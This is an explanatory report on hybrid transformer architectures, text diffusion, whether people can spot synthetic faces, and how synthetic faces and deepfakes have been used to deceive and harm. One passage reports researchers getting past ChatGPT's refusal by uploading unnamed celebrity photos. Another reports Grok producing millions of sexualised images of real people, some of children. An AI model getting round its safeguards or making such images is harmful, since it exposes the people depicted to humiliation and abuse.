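Three-quarters of K3's layers use recurrence, so it is not a transformer by a strict reading of the 2017 design, in which only attention moves information between positions. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that K3 also has no position encoding, a standard part of the transformer. The recurrent layers may replace it, since they process tokens in sequence and can therefore supply the word order.

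The case for still calling K3 a transformer is stronger. It has the same overall structure as other transformers, with layers that alternate between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately. Its full-attention layers still connect any two tokens directly, which was the transformer's main advantage over recurrent networks. Removing these layers would save more memory, but developers keep them because a fixed-size summary loses details that the model may need later.

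Raschka classifies models that mix transformer and state-space components by which component is the main one. He calls Kimi Linear a transformer with state-space components, but describes models such as IBM's Granite 4.0 as state-space models with transformer components. He concedes that they could all go in a single category. Under his classification, K3 is still a transformer, because he describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. Outsiders can't classify the leading closed models as confidently, because the developers publish few details of the layers.

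### Text diffusion

Diffusion has also spread from images to text. Tokens can't be made slightly noisy as pixels can, so during training these models replace a random share of the tokens in a passage with blanks and learn to predict the missing ones from the tokens on both sides, much as BERT did. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills in several at each step.

Generating text by diffusion can be faster than writing one token at a time. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes an ordinary language model 2,000 steps, while a diffusion model might need 64. But tokens chosen in the same step may not fit together. Raschka repeats an example in which a model has to pick New York, New Orleans, Mexico City or Panama City. "New" is a likely first word and "City" a likely second word, so a model that chooses both at once may answer "New City". Taking more steps avoids such errors but is slower.

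Another objection to text diffusion models came from a widely cited study, which found that they need about 16 times as much training computation as ordinary language models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this. With the older methods they got a similar figure, 17.8. It fell to 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order in which the models fill in blanks, instead of in random orders.

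The rest of the improvement came mostly from writing in blocks. The model finishes one short block of text before starting the next, and fills in blanks in parallel only within a block. This change and a more efficient network together cut the figure to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4. But a model that writes blocks of 4 can produce at most four tokens at once, and with blocks of one token it would be an ordinary language model. The gap therefore narrows partly because smaller blocks make diffusion models work more like ordinary language models.

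Wang and colleagues cite openly available diffusion models that write about 2.5 times as fast as models that write one token at a time, with similar accuracy, and commercial systems whose developers report up to 10 times the speed. Their own tests used small models, trained with at most about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, so the figures may not hold for leading systems. Every model they trained, with or without diffusion, was a transformer. Text diffusion is an alternative to writing one token at a time, but so far it has mostly relied on transformers.

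## Can people tell a synthetic face from a real one?

Untrained people often can't tell a well-chosen synthetic face from a photograph. In several experiments, those who judged one face at a time were right about half the time or less. They did better with faces from some generators, and a few minutes of training can help. Much of the evidence concerns faces from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, but recent studies have also tested diffusion models.

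### The 2022 experiments

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 photographs of real people of similar age, sex, race and general appearance. 315 people each judged 128 of these faces as real or synthetic, one at a time. Their average accuracy was 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

Another 219 people first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and then got feedback after every picture. Their accuracy was 59.0%, nearly 11 percentage points higher than the untrained group's. Later papers report this result inconsistently. For example, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, write that feedback did not improve accuracy.

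In a third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48, according to *Synthetic faces are more trustworthy than real faces*, a short account of the experiment. The difference is 7.7%, or about a third of a point. Smiles don't explain the difference, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% compared with 58.8%), according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*.

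A later study found the same preference with newer pictures. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that real faces got the lowest trust ratings, 4.03 on average, and faces from a diffusion model got the highest. A separate group of 169 people had found the diffusion faces less realistic than GAN faces, so a face can evidently look trustworthy without looking especially real. These ratings don't measure whether people would act on their trust, for example by lending money to the person in the picture.

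### Hit rate, sensitivity and bias

Accuracy alone can be misleading, because it depends on both a person's ability to tell synthetic faces from real ones and their general readiness to call faces synthetic. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which starts from two percentages. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic faces that a person calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real faces that the person calls synthetic. Someone who calls every face synthetic has a hit rate of 100%, but is right only half the time if half the faces are real.

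Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the ability to tell the faces apart, and the criterion, c, measures bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If someone answers "synthetic" for 84% of the synthetic faces and 50% of the real ones, d′ is about 1 and c is about −0.5. A negative c indicates a bias towards answering "synthetic", and a positive c indicates a bias towards "real".

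A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the faces apart. A negative d′ means the person notices some difference but interprets it the wrong way round. In the first of the 2022 experiments, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues measured a d′ of −0.09, with no bias, so people were more or less guessing.

### Hyperrealism

That average hid a difference between white faces and others. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed the same data by race. People judged 69.5% of the white synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the white real ones. For other faces, the figures were about 50% for both synthetic and real.

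Miller and colleagues call this effect AI hyperrealism. They repeated the test on 124 white Americans, using only the white faces, and found the effect again. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human (d′ = −0.49). The three faces that people most often took for human were all synthetic. The participants who made the most mistakes about synthetic faces also tended to be the most confident.

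The researchers used face-space theory, an established account of how people perceive faces, to explain hyperrealism. The theory treats each face as a point in a space whose many dimensions represent ways in which faces differ. Most faces cluster around the average face at the centre, while unusual ones lie further out and are easier to remember. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs best, so its faces may lie even closer to the centre than real ones do. People may then find them familiar and take that familiarity as a sign that they are real. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training set were white, which could explain why the effect appeared only for white faces.

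Miller and colleagues then asked 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were synthetic, to rate them on one of 14 qualities. The synthetic faces seemed more average, more familiar, better proportioned and less memorable than the real ones. The first group had wrongly treated good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a real face. They had correctly treated attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a synthetic one, but this did not make up for the other errors.

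A program that used only the 14 ratings sorted the faces with 94% accuracy. People's impressions therefore contained enough information to identify these StyleGAN2 faces, but people misread it. Dawel, George and colleagues used this finding to build a training method, described in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, that teaches people to use their overall impression of a face instead of searching for flaws.

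Whether averageness makes synthetic faces convincing is less certain. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) measured the positions of 478 points on each of 1,200 faces, split equally between real faces, faces from StyleGAN2 and faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Both kinds of synthetic face were closer to the average than the real ones. But within each kind, people classified the more average faces about as accurately as the less average ones, whatever the sex or race of the person shown.

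This result weakens the face-space explanation but does not rule it out. The measurements covered face shape but not skin or hair, and a face that is average in shape may not look average to a viewer. Averageness was more clearly linked to trust, at least for GAN faces. In five of the eight combinations of sex and race, the more average GAN faces got higher trust ratings. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that the truncation trick, which moves a GAN's faces towards the average, may be partly responsible.

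### Super-recognisers and five minutes of training

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether this skill extends to spotting synthetic faces. They used 80 faces from StyleGAN3 and 80 real photographs. In one task, participants saw a single face for up to 10 seconds and answered "real" or "not real". In the other, different participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and chose the synthetic one.

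Some groups had about five minutes of training first. They saw six synthetic faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or oddly drawn hair, and an explanation of each flaw. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and saw the flawed examples again. The trained and untrained groups were different people.

| Group | Synthetic faces caught (single face) | d′ (single face) | Correct choices (two faces) |
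|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained controls, recruited online | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Untrained controls, from a research database | 30% | −0.47 | 42% |
| Untrained super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Trained controls, recruited online | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Trained super-recognisers | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

The percentages for single faces are hit rates, so they don't measure mistakes on real photographs. Untrained super-recognisers caught only 41% of the synthetic faces, but their d′ was close to zero, which implies that they also called about 40% of the real faces synthetic, so their overall accuracy was about 50%. The trained controls caught 51%, but they must have called about half of the real faces synthetic too, so they were still guessing.

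All three untrained groups were biased towards answering "real", and this bias disappeared with training. Part of the controls' improvement from 31% to 51% therefore came from being more willing to call any face synthetic. The task with two faces removes this effect, because one of the two is always synthetic. In that task, trained controls scored only 6 points higher than untrained controls, and still no better than chance. Only the trained super-recognisers did reliably better than guessing in both tasks.

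Training helped super-recognisers and controls by similar amounts. If super-recognisers already relied on spotting flaws, a lesson about flaws should have helped them less, so Gray and colleagues suspect that they use other cues. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes another study, which tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people on faces without obvious flaws. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, while combining those of ordinary participants did not, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*. Pooling answers cancels out random errors, but it can't help when people share the same wrong idea or have no useful information.

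Gray and colleagues say their participants scored lower than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 produces more realistic faces. That is doubtful, because StyleGAN3 mainly improved animations, not still portraits. The choice of pictures could also explain the difference, since three-quarters of the faces were white and none were partly covered by glasses, hats or hands.

Training can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people on real faces and on synthetic ones made by StyleGAN2 and diffusion models. Halfway through, one group had a lesson on the flaws in synthetic faces while the other had a coffee break. Afterwards, the trained group caught more synthetic faces than the other group, but also mistook more real faces for synthetic ones.

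### An experiment in which people did better

Sulimani and colleagues tested 54 people without any training, who correctly classified 64.9% of synthetic faces and 64.7% of real ones, with no bias towards either answer. Their accuracy was well above that of the untrained groups in the StyleGAN experiments.

The synthetic faces came from Generated Photos, a commercial website where customers can choose features such as age, hair colour and expression. The study does not identify the type of model behind the site. The real faces came from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for research. All were white and had neutral expressions. The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and cropped them to an oval that showed only the inner face, without hair or background.

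Cropping should make the task harder, since it removes places where flaws often appear, but using unrelated sources for the real and synthetic faces may have made it easier. In the StyleGAN experiments, the real faces came from FFHQ, the generators' training set, so both kinds had a similar photographic style. In this study, participants might have noticed differences in lighting or skin texture between the two sources. Two-thirds of them mentioned skin and other surface details when explaining their choices.

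The participants had also seen each face twice before, first to rate its attractiveness and then in a memory test. They remembered the synthetic faces better than the real ones (72.9% correct versus 66.6%), although Miller and colleagues' finding that StyleGAN2 faces seemed less memorable would suggest the opposite. The experiment shows that people can spot some synthetic faces, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that they are poor at spotting StyleGAN faces.

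### Pictures of people the viewer knows

A fake picture of a celebrity, unlike one of an invented person, has to look like a specific person as well as like a photograph, so fans might notice mistakes. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, using ChatGPT, which passed its instructions to a diffusion-based version of DALL-E.

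In one study's first experiment, researchers gave ChatGPT real photographs and asked for fictional people with similar features and backgrounds. They then adjusted the generated images' colour, brightness and sharpness to match the photographs. The 110 participants correctly judged whether a face was real or synthetic only 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50, so hyperrealism isn't limited to GANs.

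The researchers then used ChatGPT to make new pictures of 100 celebrities. It refused requests that named a celebrity, but usually complied when they uploaded a photograph without a name. These pictures are closer to deepfakes than to synthetic faces. A new group of 115 participants was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Knowing a celebrity's face helped people recognise real photographs but not fakes. Kramer and colleagues estimated that people accepted 59% of real photographs of the least familiar celebrities and caught 34% of the fakes. For the most familiar celebrities, they accepted 79% of real photographs but caught only 29% of the fakes. Familiarity seems to have made people more willing to accept any good likeness.

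Comparing a picture with other photographs helped more. When participants saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, their accuracy rose to 58%, and they caught an estimated 56% of the fakes, up from 32%. In the last experiment, people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to pick out the fake or say there was none. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who doubts a picture of a public figure can therefore compare it with others. This is rarely possible with an invented person, who may have only one picture.

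### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

Swindlers can also clone voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether people who are good at spotting fake faces are also good at spotting fake voices. Each of the 172 participants judged 20 real faces and 20 from Adobe Firefly, as well as 20 real voices and 20 clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator.

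Participants correctly classified 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices. Skill with faces is a poor guide to skill with voices, since scores on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the other. This link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a weak link may still exist, especially because 40 judgements per task give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

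Confidence carried over much more strongly, so people who felt sure about faces generally felt sure about voices too. They tended to be more confident when they judged a face correctly, but their confidence about voices was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The face scores were also much better than in the StyleGAN experiments and showed no hyperrealism. Participants had seen labelled examples and practised with feedback, which may have helped. Those who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate, so the Firefly faces may also have had a recognisable look.

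### From experiments to social media

Researchers usually removed faces with obvious flaws before running these experiments, which makes generators look more reliable than they are. Miller and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that people who use synthetic faces online also pick out the good ones. That seems right for judging the risk from fake profiles, since a swindler needs only one convincing face.

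A bigger difference is that half the faces in most of these experiments were synthetic, while the share on a typical social network is probably much lower. Suppose that 10 profiles in 1,000 have synthetic faces. Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers, the best group in their study, caught 64% of the synthetic faces, but their scores imply that they also called a little over a third of the real ones synthetic. At those rates, they would catch about 6 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 350 real people. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the profiles they flagged would be fake, so even the most skilled viewers would need other evidence before acting on a suspicion.

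Participants also knew that some faces were fake and had to give an answer for each one, whereas people scrolling through social media get no such warning. Ivory and colleagues argue that people normally assume a picture is genuine unless something makes them suspicious, so they probably notice fewer fakes in everyday life than in experiments. But a social media profile also offers clues that the experiments left out, such as old posts, mutual friends and other pictures of the same person.

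Finally, new generators appear faster than experiments on people can be completed. None of the studies described here tested Google's Nano Banana or OpenAI's GPT-Image. Newer pictures are not always harder to spot, as the low realism ratings for diffusion faces show. But a lesson about middle teeth and badly drawn hair helps only while generators keep making those mistakes.

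## How have synthetic faces been used to deceive and harm people?

Portraits of people who do not exist have mostly been used as profile pictures for fake accounts that sell things, run scams or spread propaganda. The best-documented harm involves real people's faces, especially in sexual images made without consent and impersonations that trick victims into sending money, and many of these fakes did not require a GAN.

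### Profiles of invented people

In 2019 a LinkedIn profile under the name Katie Jones described her as a Russia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The profile had 52 connections, including a deputy assistant secretary of state and Paul Winfree, an economist being considered for the Federal Reserve board. In *Experts*, an Associated Press investigation, Satter (2019) found that neither the think tank nor the university on the profile had any record of her. Several experts thought that a GAN had made the portrait. One listed inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on a cheek.

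Other experts thought the profile looked like the work of a foreign intelligence service, but Satter did not establish who ran it or whether it obtained any information. The quality of the face may not have mattered much, since Winfree told Satter, "I literally accept every friend request that I get". Many of the roughly 40 other connections who spoke to the AP also routinely accepted strangers.

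In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of more than 900 pages, groups and accounts that promoted The Beauty of Life (TheBL), a media outlet linked to the publisher of *The Epoch Times*. Fake accounts ran the groups, increased their membership and posted TheBL's material. *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib et al., 2019) drew attention to the network's large-scale use of AI-generated profile pictures. Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* reports "dozens" of these pictures, while an entry in the AI Incident Database mentions 18 faces that the researchers thought a GAN had probably made. Even dozens would be a small part of a network that size.

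Commercial firms used synthetic faces too. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* describes how Rally Forge, an American political consultancy, ran fake accounts that left thousands of comments on behalf of its clients. Some of the accounts had AI-generated pictures. Most of the comments seem to have drawn little response.

Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher at Stanford University, received a sales pitch on LinkedIn from a "Keenan Ramsey" whose portrait had one earring, strands of hair that vanished and reappeared, and eyes in the exact middle of the picture. The message led her and her colleague Josh Goldstein to discover, within a few weeks, more than 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with what appeared to be GAN faces.

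For NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022), reporters asked 28 universities about 57 of these profiles. None of the 21 that replied had a record of the supposed graduates. The profiles named more than 70 businesses as employers. Many were used to message potential customers, and a real salesperson took over when someone showed interest. This let a company contact more people than LinkedIn's message limits allow. Several businesses told NPR that they had hired outside marketers and did not know about the invented faces. One marketing firm advertised two "avatar" profiles with unlimited messages for $1,300 a month.

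NPR found no illegal activity. The messages misled people about who was writing to them, but the products on offer were real.

### Why invented faces suited fake accounts

Someone who steals a stranger's photograph for a fake account risks being exposed by a reverse image search, which finds other copies of the picture online. A fresh GAN portrait has no earlier copies to find. It also has no owner who might see it and complain, as Ben Nimmo, then head of threat intelligence at Facebook's parent company, Meta, told Bond (2022) in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*. The Next Web (2020) described a network of 155 Facebook accounts, focused mainly on Southeast Asia, in which some accounts used stolen photographs and others used GAN portraits to avoid such searches. Websites supplied GAN portraits in any quantity, free or for a small fee.

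According to Meta, more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in 2022 used GAN-generated faces. This is the share of operations, not of the accounts in them.

The portraits also had weaknesses that could draw attention to the accounts they were supposed to hide. The eyes were always in the same position, and Nimmo told Bond that investigators started to recognise the pictures after looking at 200 or 300 of them. A GAN also ordinarily produces only one picture of each invented person, whereas a thief can take years of holiday photographs from a real person's account.

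### A count of GAN faces on Twitter

The most detailed study of such accounts is by Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. They collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN portraits between November 2022 and January 2024 and examined what the accounts did:

| Accounts | Main activity |
|---|---|
| 1,066 | Reposted messages from the same set of accounts, including those of Elon Musk and Fox News |
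| 246 | Replied to people with fake screenshots of Musk's posts, which led to scam websites |
| 67 | Posted text written by ChatGPT |
| 41 | Various, including spam and promotion of a single user |

The fake screenshots included instructions to search Google for certain words, and the search results led to the scams. The ChatGPT accounts could be identified by phrases in their posts such as "as an AI language model". A program for detecting automated accounts classified about 75% of the 1,420 accounts as likely bots.

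The purpose of the largest group remains unclear, because the accounts it promoted also included an anime distributor and the official account of the US president. Its members averaged about 10 followers, so few people probably saw their posts directly, though reposts can make a message look more popular than it is. By December 2023 Twitter appeared to have suspended the whole group, but only 14.9% of the other accounts.

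These accounts are not a representative sample. The researchers and another Twitter user noticed them because the accounts behaved suspiciously or their pictures had obvious flaws, so the table doesn't show what GAN faces are generally used for.

To estimate how common such faces were, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 254,275 users who had posted on 1 June 2023. Software located the eyes in each profile picture and expressed their positions as fractions of the picture's width and height. The researchers then measured how far the eyes were from their usual position in GAN portraits:

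G = (‖L − L_GAN‖ + ‖R − R_GAN‖) / (2√2)

L and R are the positions of the left and right eyes, and L_GAN and R_GAN are their average positions in 10,000 GAN faces from a commercial website. Dividing by 2√2 keeps G between 0 and 1. If the left eye is off by 0.03 and the right by 0.02 (12 and 8 pixels in a picture 400 pixels wide), G is 0.05/2.83, or about 0.018. Pictures without exactly one detectable face get a G of 1.

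The researchers examined every picture with a G below 0.02. This threshold caught 99.4% of the known GAN accounts, but it also selected 1,181 pictures from the random sample. Two of the researchers checked these by eye and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and 113 were at least likely to be, or 0.021% and 0.044% of the sample. Eye position alone is therefore poor evidence against any one account, because the two agreed that fewer than one in ten of the selected pictures were likely to be GAN faces.

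The percentages imply about 8,500 to 17,900 accounts among Twitter's roughly 40 million daily active users. Yang and colleagues call this a lower bound because their method misses heavily stretched or tilted portraits and faces from other kinds of generator. The lower percentage, 0.021%, is the safer minimum because the higher one includes pictures without any definite flaw, some of which may be real photographs. Another team estimated 0.052% using different methods.

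### Face swapping

Deepfakes are named after the Reddit user "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The method used an autoencoder with one encoder and two decoders and did not need a GAN.

Suppose someone wants to put B's face on A's body in a video. The program collects many pictures of each face and trains three networks:

1. The encoder, E, compresses a picture of either person into a short list of numbers.
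2. One decoder, D_A, rebuilds A's face from the list. Its loss is the difference between x_A and D_A(E(x_A)), where x_A is a picture of A.
3. The other decoder, D_B, does the same for pictures of B.

Because both people share the encoder, it tends to represent what their pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the lighting. Each decoder learns to add the features of one person. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of A but uses B's decoder:

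swapped face = D_B(E(x_A))

The result is B's face with A's expression, so if A is smiling and looking to the left, B is too. The program then blends this face into the original frame.

This method works without a discriminator because each training picture is its own correct answer. The faces were still somewhat blurry, and some later programs added a discriminator to sharpen them. By early 2018, a free app called FakeApp let people who could not code use the method.

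### Sexual images made without consent

Most early deepfakes were pornographic. Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classified 96% as non-consensual pornography.

DeepNude, an app released in 2019, used a GAN to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a picture of her apparently naked. Its anonymous creator told the website Motherboard that he had based it on pix2pix, a GAN that converts one kind of picture into another, and trained it on more than 10,000 photographs of naked women. He withdrew the app soon after Motherboard reported on it, but copies continued to circulate.

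The body in such a picture is invented, but the woman is recognisable, and the picture can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Better detection would therefore remove only part of the harm. Fortune (2024) described one woman who deleted her social media accounts and began seeing a therapist after failing to get face-swapped pictures of herself removed. She later hired a company to request removals, but Instagram told the company it was "not clear" that the company had the right to report the pictures on her behalf.

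The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. Grok probably did not use a GAN to do this, because xAI had described Aurora, the image model it introduced for Grok in December 2024, as a network that predicts a picture token by token.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. From this it estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of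 sexualized images* reports that the *New York Times* separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The sample was large enough that the 3 million figure has only a small sampling error. The estimate for children is less precise, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. More importantly, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. The total shows how much sexual material the tool produced, but it isn't a count of victims, because some of the pictures may show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves.

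X limited the feature to paying users and then restricted it further on 14 January 2026, though the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. His office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) attributes the spread of the images to the launch of the tool without proper safeguards. The companies had added some protections, which his office judged insufficient, and they disagreed with its conclusions. They also refused to suspend the tool until they had fixed it, and Dufresne said "I can't force them to do it", according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

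Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into whether X had failed in its legal duty to protect users from such images. It could not investigate the separate Grok service for generating them, because the law did not cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

### Impersonation for money

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The Hong Kong police said they were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

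Few deepfake frauds are well documented. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total can't serve as an estimate of losses to deepfakes because it covers every kind of impersonation, including phone calls and emails from people who used no AI. Many victims also never report a fraud, or don't know whether the voice or face was synthetic.

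Other scammers use deepfakes in advertisements aimed at thousands of people. The Tyee (2026) described a campaign on Pinterest that included a fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, promoting a programme that did not exist. The advertisements led to imitation news articles, which led to pages that collected personal details. Similar advertisements ran during Canada's 2025 election. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that about 40% of the people whose reactions it covers admitted that they had recognised the deception only later. This is evidence that they were temporarily deceived, but it does not show that they lost money.

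A false claim can keep spreading after the video that introduced it is removed. Another fake video from 2025, in which Carney appeared to announce controversial rules about cars, reached millions of views on TikTok and X. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes how influencers kept repeating the claim after fact-checkers had debunked the video and it had disappeared from TikTok.

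### The "Stolen Faces" network

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), published by researchers at McGill University on 12 November, describes a network of social media accounts that combined real faces, synthetic voices and machine-written text. The network had at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November they posted 3,201 videos, mostly about Canada and especially its trade war with the United States. The videos had 22.1 million views.

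One of the faces belonged to Ashley Hetherington, an American who had posted a video about dating. The network took the first 21 seconds, looped them forwards and backwards to fill 200 seconds, and added an AI voice talking about Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. Software redrew her mouth to match the new audio. Steel compared the two videos pixel by pixel, on a scale where 1 means identical. The hair scored 0.90 and the eyes 0.84, but the mouth only 0.61.

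The finished videos don't show what kind of model redrew the lips. Wav2Lip, a well-known program from 2020, was partly a GAN, while some newer programs use diffusion.

The videos probably avoided detection more easily because most of each picture was real footage. TikTok labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated. Using real footage also meant the operators didn't have to invent a person who could move and gesture convincingly. One account used a single clip of Andrei Jikh, another online creator, to make six videos with different scripts. In one he appeared to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States.

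The network's most-watched story falsely claimed that President Trump had issued a 48-hour ultimatum and that Carney had responded by cancelling $8 billion in American defence contracts. It appeared in 161 videos, which had 5.1 million views, according to CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026).

Nobody has established who ran the network. Its activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China, but this is weak evidence that any particular country or government was responsible. The accounts took both sides of the trade dispute and had no visible way of making money. The researchers suggested that the operators might be building an audience to use later, testing a service or working for someone who wanted to influence Canadians. All the accounts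 were still active on 11 November. CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026) reports that TikTok announced two days later that it had removed accounts associated with the network.

Stealing people's faces harms them, whether or not the videos sway public opinion. Cole Bennett, an influencer who comments on Alberta's politics, learned from his followers in October 2026 that videos with his face and an AI voice were circulating. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words", he told Serapio (2026) for *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*.

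The effect on voters is much harder to judge. A view count does not show how many different people watched, how long they watched or whether they believed what they saw. The 22.1 million views amount to about 6,900 per video, and one person may have seen dozens of the videos. Views can also be fake, because companies sell artificial engagement. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) describes an experiment on how well platforms detect and remove it.

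Comments provide slightly better evidence. Only 6.3% of them called a video fake or propaganda, and one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, which shows that the videos deceived some people. But commenters are a small and unusual part of an audience, and someone who recognises a fake may scroll past it without commenting. The comments also don't show that anyone changed their vote.

Covert campaigns can also attract an audience without synthetic faces. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) identified 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada and had nearly 40 million views. Some of the presenters were AI avatars, but others were paid American voice actors, who often mispronounced words in their scripts. The researchers could not confirm the channels' origin or purpose either.

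### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught in a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd that met his election opponent, Kamala Harris, at an airport near Detroit. News organisations had filmed the thousands of people who were there.

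Politicians can falsely dismiss a real scandal as misinformation, but this does not always work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the scandal appeared as text, this denial increased support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It made little or no difference when participants saw a video of the politician's own words.

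The result suggests that video was still persuasive evidence, but the experiments took place before tools that generate realistic video from text became widely available. People who now see synthetic videos every day may be more willing to accept a denial.

There is also some evidence that fakes cause more doubt than false belief. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Trump. More participants were unsure whether the video was real than were deceived by it. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but this was a correlation, so the doubt may not have caused the distrust.

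## What has machine-written text been used for, and how well does it deceive or persuade?

People have used language models to write propaganda articles, posts for fake accounts and phishing emails. Most readers can't reliably tell such text from human writing, though some people who often write with language models can. In experiments, machine-written propaganda was almost as persuasive as propaganda written by humans, and conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than a written message. There is much less evidence about effects outside experiments. The models named below, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are all transformers.

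### Can readers tell?

In an early test in 2020, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories and had it write articles of about 200 words. They did the same with smaller models, and about 80 Americans per model judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. Not counting "I don't know" answers, people were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the full GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, which showed they were paying attention. Accuracy with GPT-3 was also 52% for articles of about 500 words.

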